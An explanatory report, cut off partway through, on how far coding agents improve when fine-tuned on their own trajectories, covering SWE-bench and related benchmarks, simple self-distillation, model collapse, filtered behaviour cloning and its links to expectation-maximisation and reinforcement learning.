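# How far coding agents can improve by training on their own output without a stronger teacher

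## What does it mean to train a coding agent on its own output?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository over many turns, reading files, running commands and editing code until it submits a change. Developers can improve the model by training it further on examples of this work. The examples can come from people, from another, usually stronger model that acts as a teacher, or from the agent itself. In the last case, the agent attempts many tasks, and its developers train it on the records of those attempts. A model that only imitates itself seems to have nothing to learn, so how much this helps depends largely on what the training uses besides the model's own text.

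### One attempt at one task

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. An agent given the bug report (the "issue") might begin by searching the repository for "UsernameValidator". It finds two patterns in `validators.py` that end in `$`. These cause the bug because `$` in Python matches just before a final line break as well as at the end of a text. The agent changes both patterns to end in `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It then writes a short script to check that the validator rejects such a username, runs the project's existing tests and submits the change. Django's developers fixed the bug with the same two edits, which appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

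The model only writes text, and a program called the scaffold turns that text into actions. The scaffold supplies the prompt and the tools, runs each command in a working copy of the repository, and adds the output to what the model reads before its next turn. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of agents by this loop of commands and textual feedback.

A coding agent's score can depend heavily on its scaffold as well as its model, because scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same models in two scaffolds before fine-tuning them. OpenHands gives the model a terminal and a file editor and lets it plan for itself, while MoatlessTools leads it through fixed stages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model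 solved 1.0% of the tasks in OpenHands and 7.0% in MoatlessTools. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 3.0% and 19.0%, respectively.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Pan and colleagues write it as a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ, where each o is an observation (such as the issue text, a file, or an error message) and each a is an action by the model. The successful trajectories they collected for training averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

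### What the training does

Supervised fine-tuning takes recorded text and adjusts the model's parameters until the model is more likely to write that text itself. The quantity to minimise, in the form that Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, give for code, is in essence

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

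averaged over the examples. Here x is the task, y_t is the token at position t in the recorded answer, and p_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to that token after reading everything before it. A token with probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the sum; if training lifts the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.69. With an agent's trajectory, developers usually count only the tokens that the model wrote and treat the output of commands as context.

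The formula doesn't depend on whether the code works, so fine-tuning on a repair makes the model more likely to produce it again, whether the repair is right or wrong. Training can favor working repairs only through the choice of examples.

Which model produced the training data also matters. Data sampled from the model being trained are on-policy, while data from another model, or from an older version of the same one, are off-policy. Pan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 491 successful off-policy trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They later sampled 868 more from their own fine-tuned model and called these on-policy, although they then restarted training from the base model, so the samples strictly came from a closely related model. Off-policy data show a model how to act in situations that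 another model got into, whereas its own attempts contain the situations and mistakes that it will meet again when it works alone.

### Where new information can come from

The model's own samples are the easiest training data to obtain, but they mostly reflect what the model can already do. A coding agent's trajectories also contain file contents and error messages, which come from the repository and the interpreter and may be new to the model.

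A verifier, typically a test suite, determines whether an attempt is good. A pass or fail result provides at most one bit of information about an attempt whose record may be 19,000 tokens long. But that bit comes from outside the model, and it lets developers fine-tune on only the successful attempts, a method called filtered behaviour cloning.

A teacher adds far more, because it can provide complete solutions to tasks the student has never solved, or a probability for every possible next token. Training a student to match either is called distillation. Another source is outside data, which people have already made, such as the patches that developers merged to close old issues. The student can imitate such a patch directly. It can also see the patch while it produces training examples but not at test time, in which case the patch is called privileged information.

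These categories overlap. Tests run automatically, but somebody has to write them. SWE-Gym, the training environment that Pan and colleagues built, consists of 2,438 tasks from real Python projects, with tests written by the projects' human developers. Getting the tasks to run took the researchers about 200 hours of manual work and 10,000 hours of processor time. An agent that trains there without a teacher still learns from a good deal of human judgement, through the results of those tests.

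The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy, so it needs to know what a model can still learn from without a teacher. Distillation cannot help once the student has caught up with its teacher because, as Zhang and colleagues put it, the method "inherits the ceiling of the teacher". Other developers do have better models to learn from, but they may lack permission. Some providers also use technical measures to prevent distillation. According to BitsMinds' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5*, that model has classifiers that block distillation requests and hand them to an older model.

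### How researchers measure the gain

Most scores for coding agents come from *SWE-bench* (2023) or its variants. The original has 2,294 problems drawn from GitHub issues in 12 Python repositories, and the best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Each problem has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and must pass after the repair. The second set already passes and must still pass afterward, which guards against repairs that break something else. The model gets the issue and the repository but not these tests.

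SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems with clear descriptions and fair tests. To select them, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems in 2024. Many of the 500 are small. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 that need changes to only one or two lines, about the size of the username repair. SWE-bench Lite, the 300 tasks already mentioned, is an older and cheaper subset that excludes tasks requiring edits to more than one file.

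Absolute scores on Verified now deserve some distrust. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026, when the best published score was 80.9%. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could recite the username patch down to the line numbers. Memorisation is less of a problem when comparing one model before and after training, since the same memorised answers affect both scores, though training might also make those answers easier to recall.

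SWE-bench Pro is harder. Deng and colleagues assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files, and published 731 of the tasks. The public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI first recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a second audit put the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

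Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work at the command line, such as configuring systems, training models and debugging. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its predecessor scores 10.3%. These scores can't be compared with scores on version 2.0.

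*LiveCodeBench* (2024) tests models on programming-contest problems. In the experiments relevant here, the model reads a problem and writes one complete program, with no repository to explore and no second turn. The maintainers keep adding new problems so that testers can choose ones too recent for a model to have memorised. Zhang and colleagues use the version 6 split, which covers February to May 2025. A gain on LiveCodeBench is evidence that a model writes better programs, but little evidence of whether it would find the right file in a repository like Django.

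Success on all of these benchmarks can be measured in more than one way. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of four tasks, and succeeds four times on the first task, twice on the second, once on the third and never on the last. Seven of the 16 attempts succeed, so pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is about 44%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For two attempts drawn at random from the four, that chance is 1, 5/6, 1/2 and 0 for the four tasks, so pass@2 averages about 58%. Coverage is the share of tasks with at least one success among all the attempts, here three out of four, or 75%.

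The gap between 44% and 75% comes from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, which are an obvious target for self-training. The agent has no successful attempt to imitate on the last task. The gap is also large in real agents. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, and it solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. With eight attempts, it solved 37.8% of the tasks at least once, and with 16 attempts, 42.8%.

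### How the models in these studies compare with the best

Those numbers are low by the standards of late 2026. The strongest agents are now compared on newer tests, such as FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a patch is good enough to merge into an open-source project. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

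SWE-bench Pro allows a rougher but more direct comparison. In September 2025, Deng and colleagues measured scores of 16.2% for GPT-OSS 120B and 27.7% for Kimi K2, both open-weight models. GPT-OSS 120B is nearly four times the size of the largest model that Pan or Zhang and their colleagues trained. By November 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9% and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at 62.5%. The scaffolds differed, so the gaps are approximate.

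The top score is also somewhat inflated. By either of the two counts in OpenAI's audit, roughly a quarter of the tasks are broken in some way other than lax tests, mostly because the tests check for details that the prompt leaves out. An agent that scores 89.9% must be passing many of these tasks by guessing well or from memory. Even with a generous allowance for this, the models in most published self-training experiments score far below the frontier.

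Outsiders cannot easily check whether their results carry over to the strongest models, because the leading laboratories disclose little about how they train. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", a description that does not specify how much of the training material came from the company's own models.

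## What does a model learn from its own unchecked code?

The simplest way to train a model on its own code is to have it write solutions to many problems, then fine-tune it on all of them without testing them. A few lines of algebra show that, under ideal conditions, this teaches the model nothing on average. In practice, the results range from a gain of 13 percentage points on contest problems to the loss of half of an agent's average score. Real training departs from the ideal conditions in several ways, which explain at least part of that range.

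### Why plain copying has nothing to teach

Suppose that a model has reached a point in a program where it can continue in two ways. It picks option A with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. Fine-tuning on a very large number of its own samples amounts to choosing a new probability q for option A that minimises the average loss

$$-\left[\,0.6 \log q + 0.4 \log (1-q)\,\right]$$

This loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. It reaches its minimum of 0.673 at q = 0.6, which is the model's own probability, so the model already minimizes the loss on its own samples. The same is true for any number of options, because the cross-entropy on samples from a distribution p is the entropy of p plus a penalty that is zero only when the new distribution equals p.

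A single sample does move the model. If the model turns a score z into the probability p of option A through the usual logistic function, a sample of A pushes z up in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.4, and a sample of B pushes it down in proportion to p, or 0.6. But A turns up more often, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. For a model with parameters θ and any set of possible outputs y,

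$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Zhang and colleagues use this argument to show that naive self-training leaves a model unchanged on average. The training updates toward each possible repair cancel out, regardless of which repair works. If developers first discard the samples that fail tests, the updates no longer cancel.

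The same argument applies to agents. When developers compute the training loss only on tokens that the model wrote, each action in a trajectory is a sample from the model given everything before it. The average update is therefore zero at every turn, whatever the repository and the interpreter returned. An error message may give the model new information, but training it to imitate the actions that followed doesn't make good reactions to such messages any more likely.

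### How repetition loses variety

An average push of zero still leaves chance. Suppose that in each round the model writes n samples and then refits its probabilities to match them exactly. With ten samples it might happen to write A seven times, and the next round would then start from 0.7. Averaged over many runs, the probability of A stays at 0.6. Variety doesn't hold up as well. One measure of it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and zero when only one option is left. Sampling adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n to the new probability p′, and expected variety falls by the same amount:

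$$\mathbb{E}\left[p'(1-p')\right] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right) p(1-p)$$

With ten samples a round, variety falls from 0.24 to 0.216 after one round and to about 0.084 after ten. An option that does not appear in a round gets a probability of zero and cannot come back.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any number of options, the loop always ends with a single option, and each option's chance of surviving equals its starting probability. In the example, about 60 runs in 100 end with a model that always writes A, and the other 40 with one that always writes B. A clever solution that the model finds only 5% of the time would vanish in 95 runs out of 100. The paper's bounds put the expected time until only one option remains at between roughly 10 and 44 rounds, and its simulations suggest that the lower figure is closer.

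Model collapse is the decay of a model trained on its own output over successive generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats this decay as a random walk of the model's parameters that speeds up when the estimates are biased.

Keeping the original data in the training set limits the damage from training on a model's own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell, even though the original stories made up only a fifth of the data by the fifth generation. Replacing the originals with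 a larger synthetic collection only slowed the rise in error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed set of data that the trained models had not produced, not from human authorship.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove for a linear model that the error stays below a fixed bound if data accumulate, whereas earlier work had shown that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds if data are replaced. Seddik and colleagues can guarantee that a model stays close to its first generation only when synthetic samples are far fewer than real ones, a sufficient condition that may be stricter than necessary. In both cases, the original data mainly serve to prevent decay. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

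Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than exact refitting does, because it starts from the existing parameters and takes small steps. If a round moves the probability only a tenth of the way towards the sampled frequencies, it multiplies variety by 1 − 0.01/n, where n is the number of samples. With ten samples, the model loses 0.1% of its variety each round, compared with 10% under exact refitting. Training several times on the same samples pulls the model further towards them, so it loses more variety each round.

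Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested these predictions on a real network. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident, with the entropy of its answers, a measure of its uncertainty about each token, falling by 60% over four rounds. Its accuracy on the 20% of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

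They traced most of this sharpening to fitting each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling rule that cuts off unlikely tokens. With a single pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. That result comes from one run, and the accuracy test was insensitive, since replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers left accuracy at 56.9%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about confidence than about small changes in knowledge.

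### How the sampling rule changes the target

Developers seldom sample from a model's exact probabilities. They usually set a temperature T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

At T = 0.5, option A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, because a low temperature favors the likelier option. At T = 2 it falls to about 0.55, because a high temperature evens out the probabilities. Training on such samples moves the model toward q instead of p, so the average update is no longer zero, and drawing more samples doesn't change that. After three rounds at T = 0.5, the probability of A would go from 0.6 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, whether or not A works.

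Truncation also changes the target. A top-k rule keeps only the k most likely tokens. A top-p rule keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.8, the rule drops the third and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. This effect can compound over several rounds. Sumit and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95, and their model had only one token to choose from at 73% of positions at the start and at 90% after five rounds.

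Neither rule depends on which option is correct or changes the model's ranking of the options, so they can help only if the model already ranks its options well but spreads its probability badly among them. There is some evidence that models do this when writing code.

### Simple self-distillation

The strongest case for training on unchecked code comes from simple self-distillation, an experiment that Zhang and colleagues at Apple published in April 2026. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming-contest problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, but did not run the code or check whether it was correct. Then they fine-tuned the same model on the remaining solutions.

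For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they sampled at a temperature of 1.6, kept at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and applied a top-p threshold of 0.8. The model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hard problems it rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. All six models that they tried improved:

| Model | v6, pass@1 | v6, pass@5 | v5, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
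| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |

The v6 set has 131 problems, so the pass@1 gains of 2.1 to 12.9 points correspond to about 3 to 17 problems. On the older v5 set of 374 problems, the gains were 0.8 to 11.4 points. For the four Qwen models, pass@5 on v6 rose by more than pass@1. If training had only made each model repeat its most likely answer, pass@5 should have risen less, because five near-identical attempts are barely more likely than one to include a correct solution.

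Zhang and colleagues checked whether training at an unusual temperature only made up for a badly chosen temperature at test time. They tested the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct over a range of temperatures, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. This leaves 11.8 points of the gain from training unexplained by test temperature. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the same comparison leaves only 1.1 points unexplained.

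Two other choices may inflate the results somewhat. The original GPT-OSS-20B ran without truncation and the trained version ran with it, so some of that model's 5.3-point gain may come from the test settings. The search for good combinations of training and test temperature also used the v6 problems themselves. The training data contain no information about correctness, but this search uses a little, because it compares settings by their test scores. Neither choice is likely to explain a gain as large as that of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which also improved by 8.5 points on v5.

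In the most surprising run, Zhang and colleagues deliberately generated bad data by raising the sampling temperature to 2.0 and switching off truncation. Qwen3-30B-Instruct often drifted into a jumble of languages partway through an answer, and about 62% of its outputs contained no extractable code. After training on these outputs, the model still reached 48.1%, 5.7 points above its starting score. This was the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model. The model therefore can't have improved mainly by learning from correct programs.

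### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value that comes after `if n ==`, only one continuation is right, but many wrong tokens each have a small probability. At a "fork", several continuations could work. For example, a function might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, each leading to a different solution. A single temperature has to serve both kinds of position, so a setting low enough to keep the model accurate at locks makes it take the same branch at almost every fork, while one high enough to vary the branch causes errors at locks.

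Training on truncated samples drawn at high temperature affects locks and forks differently. At a lock, truncation usually leaves only one or two tokens, so the training target puts nearly all the probability on the right one. At a fork, several tokens survive, and the high temperature makes their probabilities more even. After training, the model can run at a higher temperature with less risk of choosing a wrong token at a lock.

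A toy program illustrates this. Every successful path through it passes one fork and three locks. Before training, the model has a 75% chance of choosing the right token at each lock, and so about a 42% chance of getting all three right. Training raises these chances to 94.8% and about 85%. When each version uses its best test temperature, overall success rises from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the best temperature rises from 0.64 to 2.09. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct show a similar pattern. After training, its top-ranked tokens hold more of the total probability, and raising the temperature spreads its choices over more of the tokens that survive truncation.

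This makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that training is necessary. In the toy example, the trained model is the old model with the training-time sampling rule built in, so sampling from the old model in two stages, first truncating as in training and then applying the test settings to what is left, would give the same 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument, but no experiment, in response to a related proposal to truncate first and set the temperature afterwards. If a real network does better than two-stage sampling, the additional gain must come from how it generalises from one piece of code to another.

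The near-gibberish run is harder to explain this way. Without truncation, a model that matched its target perfectly would be the old model at twice the temperature. Zhang and colleagues accept that test-time settings could reproduce such a model. Yet the old model's best score in their temperature sweep was 43.5%, while the trained model scored 48.1%. A looser truncation threshold at test time may explain part of the difference.

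Repeated training on the same samples may explain more of the improvement. The instruct models trained for 2,500 steps with 32 sequences per step, or about eight passes over the data. Two passes were enough to sharpen the small model in the trivia experiment, and the theory of locks and forks doesn't account for repetition. The thinking models and GPT-OSS-20B trained for 300 steps, or about one pass, and two of the three improved by only 2 to 3 points. These three models also started from higher scores, so the comparison is only suggestive.

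### From single answers to agents

These gains all come from single-answer contest problems, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models on other skills. The two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores in mathematics, general programming and code reading. Smaller models' scores were less stable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of writing shell code, a skill that matters for agents that work through a terminal.

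No independent replication of simple self-distillation seems to have appeared, and the closest comparable experiment had the opposite result. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) mainly studies models that check their own answers, but it also reports training an earlier release of Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions to coding problems. The model's scores fell on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the model's likely tokens even more likely, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 1.6 for the 4-billion-parameter instruct model they trained. That difference might be part of the cause, but it can't fully explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and still found small gains. The safest conclusion is that training on unchecked code can help or hurt, depending on the model and on settings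 that nobody yet knows how to choose without a test.

For agents, the most direct evidence comes from *daVinci-Agency* (2026). This project built long tasks out of real pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit to a repository. It linked up to five related ones into a chain. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, attempted the tasks, and the researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own trajectories, so no stronger model supplied the solutions. They compared training on unfiltered trajectories with training on filtered ones, using 1,181 tasks in each case. Scores run from 0 to 1:

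| Benchmark | GLM-4.6 | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The fall from 0.608 to 0.090 on SWE-bench Verified is much larger than expected from the zero-gradient argument, so something about the training must have been far from the ideal case, but the paper does not establish what. The researchers trained for two passes over the data and don't report GLM-4.6's sampling temperature. Each task in a chain also starts from the code the agent left after the previous task, so one bad patch can spoil the rest of the chain. The agent used different scaffolds for data collection and SWE-bench,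 but this was also true of the filtered version, which did not collapse.

GLM-4.6 also seems easy to damage by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on 66,000 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another developer's model, lowered its SWE-bench score to 0.404. Fine-tuning it instead on a version of the project's own data built from single pull requests lowered the score to 0.166. Some of the harm in the unfiltered run may therefore come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from mistakes in the trajectories.

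Unlike the unfiltered data, the filtered data in this experiment drew on outside information, namely known human solutions. GLM-4.6 compared each patch with the one the project's developers had merged, gave written feedback for up to three rounds of revision, and kept only trajectories that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Even so, the model trained on the filtered data scored only 0.016 higher than the original model on average. All of that gain came from SciCode, and the average of the other four benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.485. The experiment is strong evidence that training on unchecked trajectories can ruin an agent, but much weaker evidence that training on checked ones improves it.

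## How does training on successful attempts work?

Discarding failed attempts makes fine-tuning push the model towards successful ones. Suppose that only option A works in the earlier example, where the model picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Discarding every sample of B leaves an average push of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 towards A, with no push towards B to offset it. Filtered behaviour cloning, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, does the same with whole attempts at a task.

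### The procedure

One round has six steps:

1. Choose tasks that come with an automatic check, such as a test suite.
2. Have the current model attempt each task k times.
3. Run the check on every attempt.
4. Keep the trajectories that pass.
5. Balance the data, for instance by limiting how many trajectories each task contributes.
6. Fine-tune a model to imitate what is left.

The developers then start again with the new model.

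Suppose an agent passes three tasks with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and attempts each ten times. At those rates it collects 9, 2 and 0 passing trajectories, so 82% of the training data come from the task it already passed most of the time. Its average success rate is 0.37. If it learned to reproduce its successes perfectly, it would always solve the first two tasks, and the average would rise to 0.67. The average can rise further only if something the agent learns from the first two tasks also helps with the third.

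### From STaR to ReST-EM

Researchers first used the method on language models for short reasoning problems. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. They kept the reasoning that led to the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. The model made one attempt per question, and the questions it failed produced no training data. The researchers therefore showed it the correct answers to those questions and asked for reasoning that led to them. With this addition, the model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

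In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran a single round of this training with up to 100 attempts per question, and called the method rejection sampling fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B solved 41.7% of grade-school math word problems after this training, compared with 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on human solutions. ReST, another method from 2023, graded attempts on a scale instead of pass or fail, and raised the score needed for inclusion in the training data as training went on.

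ReST-EM simplified ReST by marking each solution as pass or fail. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using competition mathematics and 2,342 introductory programming problems with tests. The models learned more from their own passing solutions than from human ones. In mathematics, this held even with one solution per question from each source, for about 5,000 questions. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself.

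### What the model learns to imitate

For a given task, let p(τ) be the probability that the agent produces the trajectory τ, and let R(τ) be 1 if τ passes the check and 0 if it fails. The pass rate P is the total probability of the passing trajectories. Keeping only the passes amounts to sampling from a new distribution:

$$q(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{P}$$

On a task with a pass rate of 0.2, training makes every passing trajectory five times as likely as before and reduces the probability of every failing one to zero. The passing trajectories stay in the same proportions to each other. If the agent writes a clumsy repair four times as often as an elegant one, and both pass, it will still do so after training.

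Fine-tuning on the passes minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows. This divergence is the average, over trajectories drawn from q, of the logarithm of q's probability divided by the model's. Before training, that ratio is 1/P for every passing trajectory, so

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = -\log P$$

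With logarithms to base 2, this comes to 0.15 bits for the task with a pass rate of 0.9 and 2.3 bits for the task at 0.2. A task that the agent solves once in a hundred attempts would give 6.6 bits. A pass on a rarely solved task therefore carries more information about how the model should change. A test result still provides at most one bit on average, because hard tasks mostly produce failures, which are expected and so carry little information. For the third task, q is undefined because there is no success to condition on.

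The same conditioning works at the level of single actions. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the new probability of an action as its frequency at that point among successful attempts, which by Bayes' rule is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here π is the original model, s is everything that has happened so far, V is the chance of passing from there, and Q is that chance once the agent has taken action a. Suppose that at some point in the second task, the agent runs the project's tests half of the time. It succeeds in 30% of the attempts where it runs them and 10% of those where it doesn't, or 20% overall. Conditioning on success raises the probability of running the tests from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.75. An action that makes no difference to success keeps its old probability. With enough attempts, the effects of irrelevant turns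 average out, so nobody has to work out which of an agent's 19 turns mattered.

Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, but the gain may be very small. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and a model picks each half of the time, one round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. By the formula above, the model would need about 230 rounds to choose the better option 99% of the time. Developers can detect this failure without running new attempts by comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the successful trajectories. If these have barely changed, the success rate hasn't changed much either.

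The slow case arises when success depends on luck, because a model can copy the choices made in a lucky attempt but not the luck. Most repair tasks don't depend on luck in this way, because the same command in the same repository usually gives the same output. A perfect fit to q would therefore solve any such task that the agent had some chance of solving. Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, are an exception. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, ran each task's tests 50 times and removed the tasks with inconsistent results.

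Real fine-tuning only approximates q. The second task has only two passing trajectories, so the agent may memorise those two patches instead of learning how to find such bugs. Russo's guarantee doesn't cover memorisation of this kind.

### The link to expectation-maximisation and reinforcement learning

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the successful trajectory. For any distribution q over passing trajectories, and a model with parameters θ and pass rate P_θ, Jensen's inequality gives

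$$\log P_\theta \;\ge\; -D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

In the expectation step, developers sample attempts and keep those that pass, which gives the q that makes the two sides of the bound equal for the current model. In the maximisation step, they hold q fixed and fine-tune the model to shrink the divergence, which raises the lower bound on its pass rate. For the second task, the divergence starts at 2.3 bits. If fine-tuning halves it, the new pass rate must be at least 0.45, so ten attempts in the next round would average at least 4.5 passes instead of two. The bound applies only to the training tasks, and only if the samples represent q well.

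Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that exact conditioning, repeated indefinitely, converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting model already takes. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so this restriction excludes very little in principle, but in practice a repair that the agent would write once in a billion attempts will never appear in the data. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no refinement of the algorithm helps if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer.

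Filtering is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods change a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. When the reward is R, the expected reward is the pass rate, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

A failed attempt has reward R = 0 and adds nothing to the training update, while a passing attempt contributes as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues derive STaR this way, as an approximation to standard reinforcement learning. STaR takes several training steps on the same batch of data, whereas standard reinforcement learning would draw fresh samples from the model as it changes.

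This gradient doesn't penalise failure, so in the running example the agent learns nothing from the 19 of its 30 attempts that failed. Ignoring failures keeps training stable. Training can raise the probability of a good trajectory only as far as 1, but it can lower the logarithm of a bad trajectory's probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of STaR, ReST and ReST-EM to their dropping negative examples. Reinforcement learning methods that also train on failures need some other safeguard against instability.

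### The bias towards easy tasks

If developers pool all passing trajectories, each task influences the first update in proportion to its number of passes, and training pushes up the average pass rate. If they give each solved task equal weight instead, the gradient for a task becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta P_\theta}{P_\theta} = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$$

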